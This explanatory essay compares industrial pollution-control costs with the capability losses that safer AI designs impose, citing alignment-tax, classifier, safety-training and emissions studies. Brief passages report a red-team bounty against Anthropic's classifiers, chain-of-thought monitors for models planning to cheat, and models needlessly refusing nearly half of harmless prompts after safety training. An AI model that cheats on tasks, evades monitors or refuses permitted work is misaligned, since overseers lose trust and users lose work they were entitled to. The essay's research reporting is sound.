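# How industrial compliance costs differ from the capability penalties of safer AI designs

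## What is the difference between a compliance cost and a capability penalty?

To meet safety rules, industries usually spend money on equipment, staff and testing, and accept some delay. A coal-fired power station, for example, can cut its sulphur emissions by fitting a scrubber, a device that washes the exhaust gas before it leaves the chimney. The scrubber is expensive to build and run, but customers get the same electricity as before. Making an AI system safer, however, may reduce what it can do for customers. Suppose a developer, worried about what an AI system might do unsupervised, builds one that answers questions and makes forecasts but never acts on its own. This system may well be safer, but a company that wanted software to book freight, negotiate with carriers and pay invoices could use it only for advice on those jobs.

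The scrubber is a *compliance cost*, which is money and time spent to meet a rule while the product does what it did before. The advice-only system has a *capability penalty*, which means it can do less because its makers made it safer. Researchers call such a system *non-agentic AI* because it is designed to answer, predict or explain without pursuing goals through its own actions.

The distinction matters because people often argue that AI developers could absorb large safety costs and stay in business, as refiners, steel mills and chemical makers did. The evidence for that argument is mostly about compliance costs. Whether it applies to AI developers depends on how similar the effects of a capability penalty are to those of a compliance cost.

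People often reason about AI by analogy with older technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI, some of them on domestic safety regulation, and notes that the European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer thinks each case offers lessons, but he judges nonphysical assets far harder to govern than physical ones. He also reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy. Critics cited by Hatz object that AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, that software is hard to detect, and that AI develops fast and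 unpredictably. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even where it fails to transfer, because we learn from finding out why a policy would not work for AI. That seems right, and it is a reason to test the analogy one difference at a time.

### Three alignment taxes

Aligning an AI system means, roughly, making it do what people want. AI researchers call the extra burden of doing this, compared with building an unaligned system, the *alignment tax* (or safety tax). LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion site for AI safety, includes developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. The term therefore covers both compliance costs and capability penalties.

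Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) separates compliance costs from capability penalties. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning a model, including researchers' time, computing, and wages for the people who rate its answers. Leike roughly guessed that this tax for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three by the time Leike wrote, because the team could reuse data and code. Both taxes are compliance costs, similar to those a power station owner faces.

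A *performance tax* is a capability penalty. It is the amount by which a more aligned version of a model scores below the original on some capability. Leike's example was DALL·E 2. OpenAI launched this image generator with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Two rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and won more users, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. He judged, without measuring it, that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a market like that, because customers who use a model over the internet can easily switch suppliers. The tax can also be negative, as Leike reports that alignment training sometimes raised scores.

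He added that companies in a highly competitive market cannot sustain a large alignment tax unless somebody enforces the same standard on all of them. According to a summary on the EA Forum, another discussion site, the AI researcher Paul Christiano treats persuading actors to accept the tax, or helping them coordinate, as one of two main ways of dealing with it. Regulation is the obvious way to coordinate, and there are decades of evidence on what happens when governments regulate ordinary industries.

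### What pollution rules have cost manufacturers

The most direct evidence comes from a US Census Bureau survey of what about 20,000 plants spent on pollution control in 2005. *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), puts operating costs that year at $20.7 billion, less than 1 percent of manufacturing output, and capital costs at $5.9 billion, less than 5 percent of new investment. The operating share was also below 1 percent in 1994. The World Resources Institute's *Relative Annual Costs and Expenditures for U.S. Manufacturing (2005)* puts the average plant's environmental costs at less than half a percent of the value of goods shipped, compared with 54 percent for materials and 16 percent for labour. In the ten industries with the highest costs, the figure was roughly 3 percent. These numbers are old, but the EPA lists no later round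 of the survey.

Spending surveys miss some effects of regulation, including the closure of factories because of the rules. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) measures productivity instead, using nearly 1.2 million yearly plant records from 1972 to 1993. Under the Clean Air Act, plants that emitted any of four pollutants faced stricter rules in counties that failed the national standard for that pollutant. The paper compares emitters with non-emitters in the same county, plants in the same industry across counties, and individual plants before and after their county's status changed. Among polluting plants that survived, the stricter rules were associated with a 2.6 percent fall in total factor productivity, which is the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials.

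A fall in productivity sounds like a loss of capability. The model in the paper shows why it is not. Let L and K be the labour and capital that a plant pays for, and let a and b be the fractions of each that go into making goods. The remainder runs the scrubbers and deals with the regulator. Output is then

Q = A · (aL)^α · (bK)^(1−α)

where A stands for the plant's technology and α for the weight of labour in production. Divide output by the inputs the plant paid for, and measured productivity comes out as A · a^α · b^(1−α). Say 3 percent of the staff and 3 percent of the equipment go to compliance. Then a and b are both 0.97, and measured productivity drops by 3 percent, yet a tonne of steel from the plant is the same steel. It took more people and machinery to make. In the terms used here that is a compliance cost.

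The 2.6 percent estimate is probably too low. Plants that can raise their prices do so, which hides lost output when it is measured in dollars, and the plants that suffered most may have closed and dropped out of the data. Correcting for both, Greenstone and colleagues estimate a loss of 4.8 percent, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, equal to 8.8 percent of manufacturing profits in the period. The effect varied widely by industry, from a loss of roughly 17 percent of productivity at organic chemical plants to a gain of 2.5 percent at pulp and paper plants. These results are compatible with the survey figures of under 1 percent because the surveys average over all manufacturing, including clean industries and lightly regulated counties, while the productivity estimate covers polluting plants where the rules were strictest.

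*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews studies of whether compliance costs drove business to rivals with laxer rules after regulations took effect. It finds that regulation harmed trade, employment, plant location and productivity in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but that these effects were small compared with general trends in production. In one of Dechezleprêtre and Sato's own studies, which covered 42 countries and 62 manufacturing sectors, imports between two trading partners rose by 0.2 percent when the gap in their energy prices widened by 10 percent.

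Some effects were much larger within a single country, where moving is easier. A study of New York State in the same review found that a county under strict air rules attracted nearly 63 percent fewer relocating plants than a county without them. An AI customer who can switch suppliers in an afternoon is arguably more like a factory owner choosing between New York counties than a steelmaker considering another continent, so the international results may understate how readily customers would leave a supplier whose safer design made its AI less capable.

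Regulation affects competitiveness when it is uneven. Dechezleprêtre and Sato observe that the question of competitiveness does not arise when two competitors face identical regulation, which is also Leike's condition. Product standards can have this effect across borders. An earlier policy brief with the same title (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2014) notes that limits on car emissions apply to domestic and foreign makers alike. The brief also gives a reason why governments accept the expense of regulation, which is that the estimated health benefits of the Clean Air Act are about a hundred times its employment costs.

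### The buy-back test

All of these studies concern goods that stayed the same while their makers' costs rose. Applying them to a weaker AI system requires converting lost performance into money, which is sometimes easy.

Suppose an insurer pays $100 a day for an AI service that processes 100 claims. A safety rule might raise the price to $125 without changing the output, or cut the output to 80 claims without changing the price. Either way, the insurer gets 0.8 claims per dollar. If it needs 100 claims processed, it can buy a day and a quarter of the slower service for $125, the same amount it would pay after the price rise. For a buyer who cares about performance per dollar and can buy as much as it likes, a 20 percent loss of output therefore equals a 25 percent price rise. More generally, losing a fraction p of the output is equivalent to a price rise of p/(1 − p). Losing a tenth of the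 output is equivalent to an 11 percent rise, losing half is equivalent to a doubling, and losing nine tenths is equivalent to paying ten times as much.

Leike proposed measuring the performance tax as the percentage of extra computing an aligned model needs at the time of use to regain the score it had before alignment. A model that must always produce two answers, so that the better one can go to the user, has a tax of 100 percent.

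A penalty of this sort can be very large and still be bearable. Leike imagines using AI systems for alignment research that might otherwise cost 1 percent of the budget for developing a new system. A tax of 1,000 percent would raise that to 11 percent, which the researchers could pay because they are not competing to sell the result.

The conversion assumes that output adds up across units, as it does for processed claims. The assumption fails for an aircraft's range. If a safer aircraft flies only 80 percent as far and so cannot cross an ocean, buying a second one does not make the crossing possible.

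AI tasks come in both sorts, and the line between them can be a matter of degree. Take a hard problem that an unrestricted model solves in 60 percent of attempts. A safer model that solves it in 40 percent of attempts can catch up by trying twice, since the chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent. If the safer model succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, it needs 92 tries to reach 60 percent. If it never succeeds, no number of tries will do. (The sums assume that each attempt is independent of the last and that somebody can recognise a right answer, both of which are generous.)

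The *buy-back test* is whether the buyer can recover the lost performance by spending more on the safer product, through extra copies, computing or staff to work alongside it. If so, the capability penalty acts like a higher price, and the record of what costs industries have absorbed is relevant. If not, no discount makes the two products equivalent, and that record is of little use.

Whether a safer design imposes a compliance cost or a capability penalty depends on the use as much as on the product. The freight company described at the start can hire clerks to carry out what its advice-only system recommends. Their wages are a compliance cost, which the company can compare with any other expense. The same system has a capability penalty in work that must happen faster than a clerk can read, because hiring clerks would not make up for the system's inability to act.

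A low price can also fail to make up for weaker performance because of what the buyer's rivals have. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates competition on performance, on cost and on date, meaning how soon a system is ready. In one of its scenarios, several factions struggle for years over the future of the world, mostly through propaganda and coalition-building, and the better strategist beats the richer one. Having the most capable AI advisers therefore matters far more than having cheap ones, and a faction with second-rate advice does not fix its problem by buying more of it. In another scenario, the economy passes gradually to AI systems, and the designs that prevail combine performance and low cost, so a low price can make up for some weakness. Both scenarios are thought experiments, not forecasts.

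A penalty that passes the test can still be large. The 25 percent price rise in the insurance example is about eight times the share of sales that even the highest-spending American industries put into pollution control. The closest match in the studies above is organic chemicals, where productivity fell 17 percent, so producing the same output took about 20 percent more inputs. An AI developer facing a penalty of that size could cite one precedent for surviving it, though an unusual one.

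### Five differences between AI and a power station

Some other reasons to doubt the analogy come from an AI model's physical form. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how the model responds. The weights are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. The developer of a *hosted model* keeps that file on its own servers and lets customers use the model over the internet, so it can watch for misuse, tighten a safeguard or close an account. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and alter it.

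Five differences could each break the comparison with older industries:

- Separability: a scrubber is a *separable safeguard*, which an owner can add or remove without changing the rest of the plant, whereas an AI system may need a *built-in safeguard*, safety that comes from how its makers built it and that nobody can remove without remaking the product.
- Inspection: an official can sample the gas from a chimney, but *verification*, the means by which an outsider checks that a developer is keeping a rule, may be much harder when the evidence is a file of numbers.
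- Copying: a regulator can find and seal a factory, while a published set of weights can sit on any number of machines in any number of countries.
- Military value: armed states rarely compete for a dirtier power station, but they may well want the AI design that a safety rule would forbid.
- The cost of falling behind: a steelmaker that loses a year to compliance can hope to catch up, but if AI speeds up its own development a short delay might be decisive, and in the most extreme of Kokotajlo's scenarios a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses because it arrives 100 days late.

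## How much capability do safer AI systems give up?

Measured losses from making AI models safer range from almost nothing to about two-thirds of a model's score on maths and science tests. The size depends mostly on what the developer changed. Testing and reporting don't change the model, filters around a model use computing power and block a few legitimate requests, and retraining can damage the abilities that customers pay for. Researchers reduced the damage from retraining a good deal in 2026. Nobody seems to have published a measurement for AI systems that never act on their own, which may have the largest penalty.

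### Testing and reporting

AI developers' ordinary compliance costs come from testing models, guarding them against theft, hiring auditors and writing reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, neither of which changes what a model can do. There are few public estimates of what such laws cost developers, and there is no AI equivalent of the Census Bureau survey that measured how much American factories spent on pollution control.

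*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives some figures for testing. It describes a trial in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited 405 people to attack a safeguarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a method that defeated the safeguards across a whole field of dangerous questions. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. At an assumed $200 an hour, 4,720 hours would cost roughly $940,000.

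### Filters around an unchanged model

The testers were attacking an early version of a separable safeguard. It uses two *classifiers*, which are AI models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the main model's answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trains both on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, without changing the main model.

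An early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for harmful content, refused far too many legitimate requests. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

The buy-back test gives different results for the two drawbacks. Anyone willing to pay for the extra computing gets the same answers as before. But if the filter blocks a toxicologist's legitimate question, paying for more computing won't recover the answer. The toxicologist therefore faces a capability penalty, which the small average doesn't reflect because most customers never ask about chemistry.

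Both penalties then fell sharply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it, which took about 50 percent more computing. They then added a lighter classifier that reads everything and passes only what looks suspicious, about a tenth of the traffic, to the better one. The lighter classifier uses a third as much computing as the better one, so running the two in sequence takes about 43 percent of the computing that the better one would need to read everything itself. With newer models and other engineering, computing fell by a factor of 5.4.

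The largest saving in computation came from a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. Running the probe therefore adds very little computation. The finished system uses a probe as the first stage and a probe combined with a separate classifier as the second. It uses less than a fortieth of the computation that the single classifier needs, and in a trial on live traffic it flagged one in 2,000 requests.

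Since the single classifier used 50 percent more compute than the original pair, the new system uses about 1/27 as much compute as the pair. If the pair's overhead was the 23.7 percent reported in 2025, the new overhead would be a little under 1 percent. This estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models.

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Any difference in what the two will do for a customer therefore comes from the safeguards. This works only if Anthropic hosts the model, because someone running downloaded weights could leave the filters off.

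### Retraining the model

A filter blocks an answer without changing the model's ability to give it, whereas safety training changes the weights that the model also uses for mathematics, coding and everything else.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the side effects on *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Its main subject, s1.1-32B, began as an ordinary chat model from the Qwen family. Training on worked solutions had raised the model's average on three maths and science tests from 40.8 to 63.4 percent. It had also raised the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, from 16.7 to 60.4 percent.

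The researchers then gave the model safety training on 1,000 examples, using two sets. *DirectRefusal* pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a flat refusal, while *SafeChain* uses long reasoning. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8 percent, but it cut average accuracy to 32.5 percent, lower than before the model learned to reason. SafeChain left accuracy at 56.3 percent, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8 percent of the harmful questions.

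Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen original showed a similar pattern. These are the results on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science questions:

| Model | Safety training | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-32B | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
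| DeepSeek-32B | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-32B | SafeChain | 54.6% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | 34.9% | 1.2% |
| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |

SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy by 8 points without making the model safer.

The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight graphics processors. In Leike's terms, its development tax was trivial, but its performance tax was enormous. The effort needed to carry out a safety measure is therefore a poor guide to how much capability it will remove.

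It is hard to tell from average scores like these whether a customer could recover the lost accuracy by paying for more attempts. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, retraining with DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's score from 40 percent to 13.3 percent, or from 12 problems to 4. If the retrained model has a 13.3 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, four attempts per problem would bring its score back above 40 percent, provided somebody can recognise the right answers. If it always solves the same 4 problems and always fails the other 26, its average is the same but extra attempts achieve nothing.

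### How researchers shrank the loss

One suspected cause of the capability loss is that developers often take safety examples from another model. Training on them teaches the model being trained to refuse, but also pulls it towards an unfamiliar way of reasoning. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by first having the model rewrite the examples in its own words. They kept the original where a rewrite was too long or commented on the task without doing it.

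They tested s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model that Huang and colleagues studied. Ordinary training on the DirectRefusal dataset cut its average accuracy from 57.8 to 18.5 percent, while training on rewritten examples cut it only to 48.7 percent. The average safety score with rewritten examples was 96.3 percent, slightly below the 99.5 percent from ordinary training and far above the 38.3 percent before any safety training. The benefit varied by dataset. On STAR-1, rewriting raised accuracy only from 40.7 to 44.1 percent.

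Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. They suggest that it could already recognise such requests and that the examples only had to trigger refusal. If they are right, much of the accuracy loss from heavier training may be unnecessary.

Another remedy constrains the safety training itself. Each training step shifts the model's weights to improve safety, but part of that shift may harm general ability. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate the harmful part from a small set of general examples and subtract it. Standard safety training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score from 64.3 to 57.3, while the new method kept it at 63.0. The new method scored slightly lower on resistance to harmful requests, at 87.4 compared with 90.5 for standard training.

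The new method restored lost capability unevenly. Qwen's score on a test that uses deliberately misleading text fell from 77.6 to 69.5 under standard training, and the method recovered almost none of that loss. Llama3.1-8B's score for following instructions dropped from 67.3 to 43.3 after two stages of safety training. The method raised it to 57.7, still nearly 10 points below the original score.

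The method also lengthened a training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. The developer pays about 60 percent more for that stage and customers keep more of the capability, so part of the capability penalty has become a compliance cost.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim in *SAVeR²*, saying that they effectively eliminate the safety tax. They use a similar subtraction, and they reward the model separately for spotting harmful intent, avoiding harmful content, keeping its answer consistent with its reasoning and offering useful advice. On a model with 7 billion weights, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average for maths, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. They also retrained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and its general-knowledge score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

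Those averages leave out needless refusals. The researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones. The model refused 4.7 percent of them before safety training and 47.7 percent afterwards. Extra training against needless refusals brought the rate down to 22.3 percent, but the safety results published alongside the capability average match those of the version that refused 47.7 percent. The rate would be much lower in everyday use, where few prompts look so suspicious, but needless refusals are still a penalty even if maths scores hold up.

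Developers can also train for safety much earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. To one model's training text they added synthetic documents, making up about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, the ordinary model picked the misaligned one 45 percent of the time and the altered model 9 percent. Average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of this training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to a model it already has. The safety evidence comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so it is limited evidence of how a large model would behave when doing a job.

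*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the methods then available reduced the capability penalty but left a slight loss. The 2026 results are more consistent with a slight loss than with none.

### A geometric account of the trade-off

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a reason why most of a safety improvement might not reduce a model's capability, while the last part reduces it a lot. A model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in another makes the model more capable at some task. Safety training can move the point only a limited distance, called the budget, B, because developers penalise large departures from the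 original model.

What the developer can achieve depends on the angle α between the two directions. Let ΔC be the change in capability. The largest possible gain in safety, ΔS, is then

ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²)

With a budget of 1 and an angle of 120 degrees, the two directions partly oppose each other. The cosine is −0.5 and the sine is about 0.87. A developer who refuses to lose any capability sets ΔC to zero and gets a safety gain of 0.87. To get the maximum gain of 1, the developer must use the whole budget to move straight along the safety direction, which lowers capability by 0.5. The last 0.13 of safety therefore requires giving up 0.5 of capability, and each further loss of capability adds less safety. Giving up the first 0.25 raises the safety gain from 0.87 to 0.96, and giving up another 0.25 adds only 0.04.

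When the safety and capability directions are 90 degrees apart, they are independent, and safety can increase with no loss of capability. At 180 degrees, each unit of safety gained means a unit of capability lost. Below 90 degrees, safety and capability can rise together. Young treats an angle near zero as the hard case, in which gaining safety means losing almost as much capability, but the formula implies the opposite, since at zero a step towards safety is also a step towards capability. The confusion probably comes from the paper's "tax rate", which is the square of the cosine of the angle and is therefore the same at 60 degrees as at 120.

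The subtraction methods described above work similarly, but on changes to the weights. They remove the part of each step that would hurt general ability, which gives up a little safety, much as the developer does by stopping at 0.87. Young says that such matches aren't evidence for the theory, because other models of a trade-off would fit them too.

The theory also predicts that larger models will avoid some losses but not others. Some abilities interfere with safety only because the model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, so adding dimensions reduces the interference. Other abilities overlap with safety by nature. Young's example is persuasive writing, which relies on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does. A developer could tell the two kinds apart by measuring the penalty for each ability across a family of models of increasing size. If the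 penalty levels off above zero, the overlap is probably inherent in the task.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Safety and capability must correspond to straight-line directions, the changes must be small, and someone must have correctly identified the safety direction. The results also describe average inputs, and Young expects safety against deliberate attack to require giving up more capability. The paper gives no measured angle for any real model, so the 120 degrees used here is only an illustration.

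### Paying for safety with computing

Developers can sometimes make a model safer without losing capability by using more computing. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) describes such a case. When a reasoning model writes out its chain of thought, a second model can check it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. The researchers found that longer chains are generally easier to monitor, and that a developer could replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer, with similar performance and better monitoring. The smaller model needs more computing in total to do the same work, and OpenAI calls that extra computing the *monitorability tax*.

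This tax passes the buy-back test because the comparison holds capability fixed, so the only difference is cost. If the large model used $1 of computing per task and the smaller one used $1.50, the customer's price would rise by at most 50 percent. That is a large increase by the standards of pollution control, but it is easy to compare with pollution-control costs.

A smaller model that thinks longer cannot always replace a larger one. The extra thinking usually delays the answer, and a customer who needs one within a second may be unable to wait. There may also be no smaller model that can match the best one, however long it thinks. In that case, a developer that wanted easier monitoring would have to accept a weaker product.

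### AI that answers but does not act

*Scientist AI*, a proposed AI design, resembles the advice-only freight system described earlier. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and his colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system generates theories that might explain the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of flat assertions. Bengio and his colleagues intend the system to have no goals of its own, and so no reason to deceive people or resist being shut down.

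The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), that designs like this will lose to agents. His economic argument is that a system that only advises must wait for a person to read the advice and carry it out, so a company that lets its AI act will be faster and cheaper. He also argues that agents will be more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run next and which outside tools to consult, and a system that learns to make those choices well should be cleverer than one that answers passively. If he is right, the non-agentic system is slower and also gives worse advice.

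The buy-back test gives different results for these two arguments. Hiring clerks, as the freight company could, partly answers the economic argument. If a job has 200 steps and an agent takes three seconds on each, the job takes ten minutes. If a clerk needs another 30 seconds to check and carry out each step, it takes 110 minutes. A company could match the agent's daily output by running eleven such jobs at once, each with its own clerk, but it could not finish any single job in ten minutes. Gwern's argument about intelligence, if correct, is a bigger problem for the non-agentic design, because clerks can't supply an insight that the system never had.

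Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task, could provide the abilities people expect from a general agent, including the ability to automate AI research. His argument is weakest where the services must be combined, since a system that coordinates many of them towards a distant goal starts to look like an agent.

One can also accept Gwern's point about learning without accepting his conclusion, because choosing which calculation to run next is a much narrower kind of action than sending an email or moving money. A designer could allow the first kind of action and forbid the second, and might still keep much of the gain in intelligence, though how much is an empirical question.

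Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could monitor an agent instead of competing with it. It would estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. Scientist AI would then be a separable safeguard, like Anthropic's classifiers. The customer would keep the agent, but the safeguard would use extra computing and wrongly block some actions. This arrangement also brings back the risks of using an agent, and safety depends on how well Scientist AI predicts harm.

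None of these arguments includes an estimate of the penalty. Nobody appears to have built a Scientist AI and an agent at equal cost and compared what they can do. A fair test would start both from the same base model, give them the same jobs, count the wages of the people who carry out the Scientist AI's advice, and record how long each job took and whether it succeeded. Without such a test, the penalty for giving up agency could be anything from a modest price increase to being unable to do whole kinds of work.

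## Have governments made an industry sell a product that performs worse?

Yes, in the early 1970s American carmakers met new limits on exhaust pollution by selling cars with less power, higher fuel consumption and rougher engines. The limits stayed in place, and engineers later more than recovered the lost performance. The United States has also banned civil supersonic flight over land since 1973, and Washington State banned phosphates in dishwasher detergent, which left some households with dirty plates. These rules imposed capability penalties, so they are more relevant to AI than what factories spent on pollution control.

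### The limits Congress set in 1970

Congress based the car emission limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970 on public health, not cost. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016), a think tank, calls the Act *technology-forcing* because no existing technology could meet its limits and manufacturers had to work out for themselves how to meet them.

The original plan was to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) by about 95 percent in the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by almost 90 percent a year later. Carmakers objected that they couldn't do this at a reasonable cost, and the government postponed the deadlines more than once. Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, list the federal limits that actually took effect, in grams per mile:

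| Model year | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 8.7 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 1973 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 1994 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The 1994 figure for nitrogen oxides is the one Congress had originally wanted by 1976.

### How the first controls weakened engines

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, ignites it with a spark, and uses the hot expanding gas to push a piston. Before catalytic converters, engineers reduced pollution mainly by changing how the fuel burned, and most of these changes hurt performance.

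One change was to lower the *compression ratio*, which is how many times smaller the mixture becomes before it ignites. Lower compression made the burning gas cooler, which reduced nitrogen oxides, and let engines run on the unleaded petrol that catalytic converters would need. But it also made engines less efficient. In an idealised engine, the share of the fuel's heat that becomes useful work is

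1 − r^(1−γ)

where r is the compression ratio and γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. Cutting r from 10 to 8 lowers the share from about 60 percent to 56.5 percent, so the engine does 6 percent less work on the same fuel.

Engineers also delayed the spark. An engine gets the most from its fuel when the pressure peaks just as the piston starts moving down. With a later spark, the fuel was still burning while the piston moved down, so less of the heat became work. More of it left through the exhaust, where it helped burn off leftover hydrocarbons.

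*Exhaust gas recirculation* sends some of the exhaust back into the cylinders. This gas has already burned, so it absorbs heat without releasing any. That lowers the temperature and reduces nitrogen oxides, which form mostly at high temperatures. The recirculated gas also makes the fuel burn more slowly and less evenly, and the mechanical carburettors that mixed fuel and air at the time couldn't adjust the mixture precisely enough to compensate. Drivers noticed their engines hesitating when they pressed the accelerator or stalling when cold.

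### How engineers recovered the performance

The catalytic converter, which most manufacturers fitted in 1975, sits in the exhaust pipe and turns carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Because it cleans the gas after combustion, engineers could go back to tuning the engine for power and economy. Like the scrubber on a power station, it is a separable safeguard that costs money but has little effect on the main process.

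The limits of 1980 and 1981 required a *three-way* converter, which removes nitrogen oxides as well. It works properly only when the engine burns about 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel by weight, and a carburettor can't hold that ratio closely. Manufacturers therefore added a sensor that measures oxygen in the exhaust and a computer that corrects the fuel supply many times a minute. Computer-controlled fuel injectors eventually replaced the carburettor. The same equipment let engineers set the fuel and spark to suit each speed and load, so parts added to cut emissions also improved power and fuel economy.

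Carburettors were in 96 percent of new cars and light trucks sold in the United States in 1975, 56 percent in 1985 and 2 percent in 1990, according to the EPA's *Automotive Trends Report* (2026). The agency names stricter emission standards as an important reason for the decline.

By 1981, pollution controls added between $875 and $1,350 to the cost of making a car, in 2002 dollars, according to estimates that Chen and colleagues collected. The cost then fell slightly while the limits stayed the same. Chen and colleagues found that vehicle prices didn't clearly follow these costs, and that the rules only slightly affected total car sales.

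### How much performance did drivers lose?

The advertised horsepower of American cars, which people often use to illustrate the loss, dropped steeply in the early 1970s partly because manufacturers changed how they measured it. In 1972, they switched from *gross* ratings, measured on a bare engine on a test stand, to *net* ratings, measured with the exhaust system and other accessories attached, so an unchanged engine got a lower number.

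The EPA's figures begin after the switch, so it doesn't distort them:

| Model year | Average horsepower | Petrol engine size (cubic inches) | Vehicle weight (pounds) | Seconds from 0 to 60 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 137 | 293 | 4,060 | – |
| 1980 | 104 | 196 | 3,228 | 15.6 |
| 1985 | 114 | 189 | 3,271 | 14.1 |
| 1990 | 135 | 185 | 3,426 | 11.5 |
| 2000 | 181 | 200 | 3,821 | 9.8 |
| 2010 | 214 | 188 | 4,001 | 8.8 |
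| 2024 | 258 | 159 | 4,354 | 7.5 |

Average horsepower reached its lowest point, 102, in 1981. Judging by the other columns, the decline seems to have come from smaller engines rather than pollution limits. Between 1975 and 1980, horsepower fell by 24 percent while engines shrank by a third, so each cubic inch produced about 15 percent more power. At that rate, engines of the 1975 size would have averaged roughly 157 horsepower. Vehicles also became lighter, so horsepower per pound fell by less than 5 percent.

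Carmakers made engines smaller mainly to save fuel. Oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s, and in 1975 Congress passed fuel-economy rules, separate from the pollution rules. Access Magazine reports that these required cars to average 18 miles per gallon in 1978 and 27.5 by 1985, compared with about 15 before. The EPA's averages are therefore weak evidence of how the first pollution controls affected performance, especially as they don't cover the years before catalytic converters arrived.

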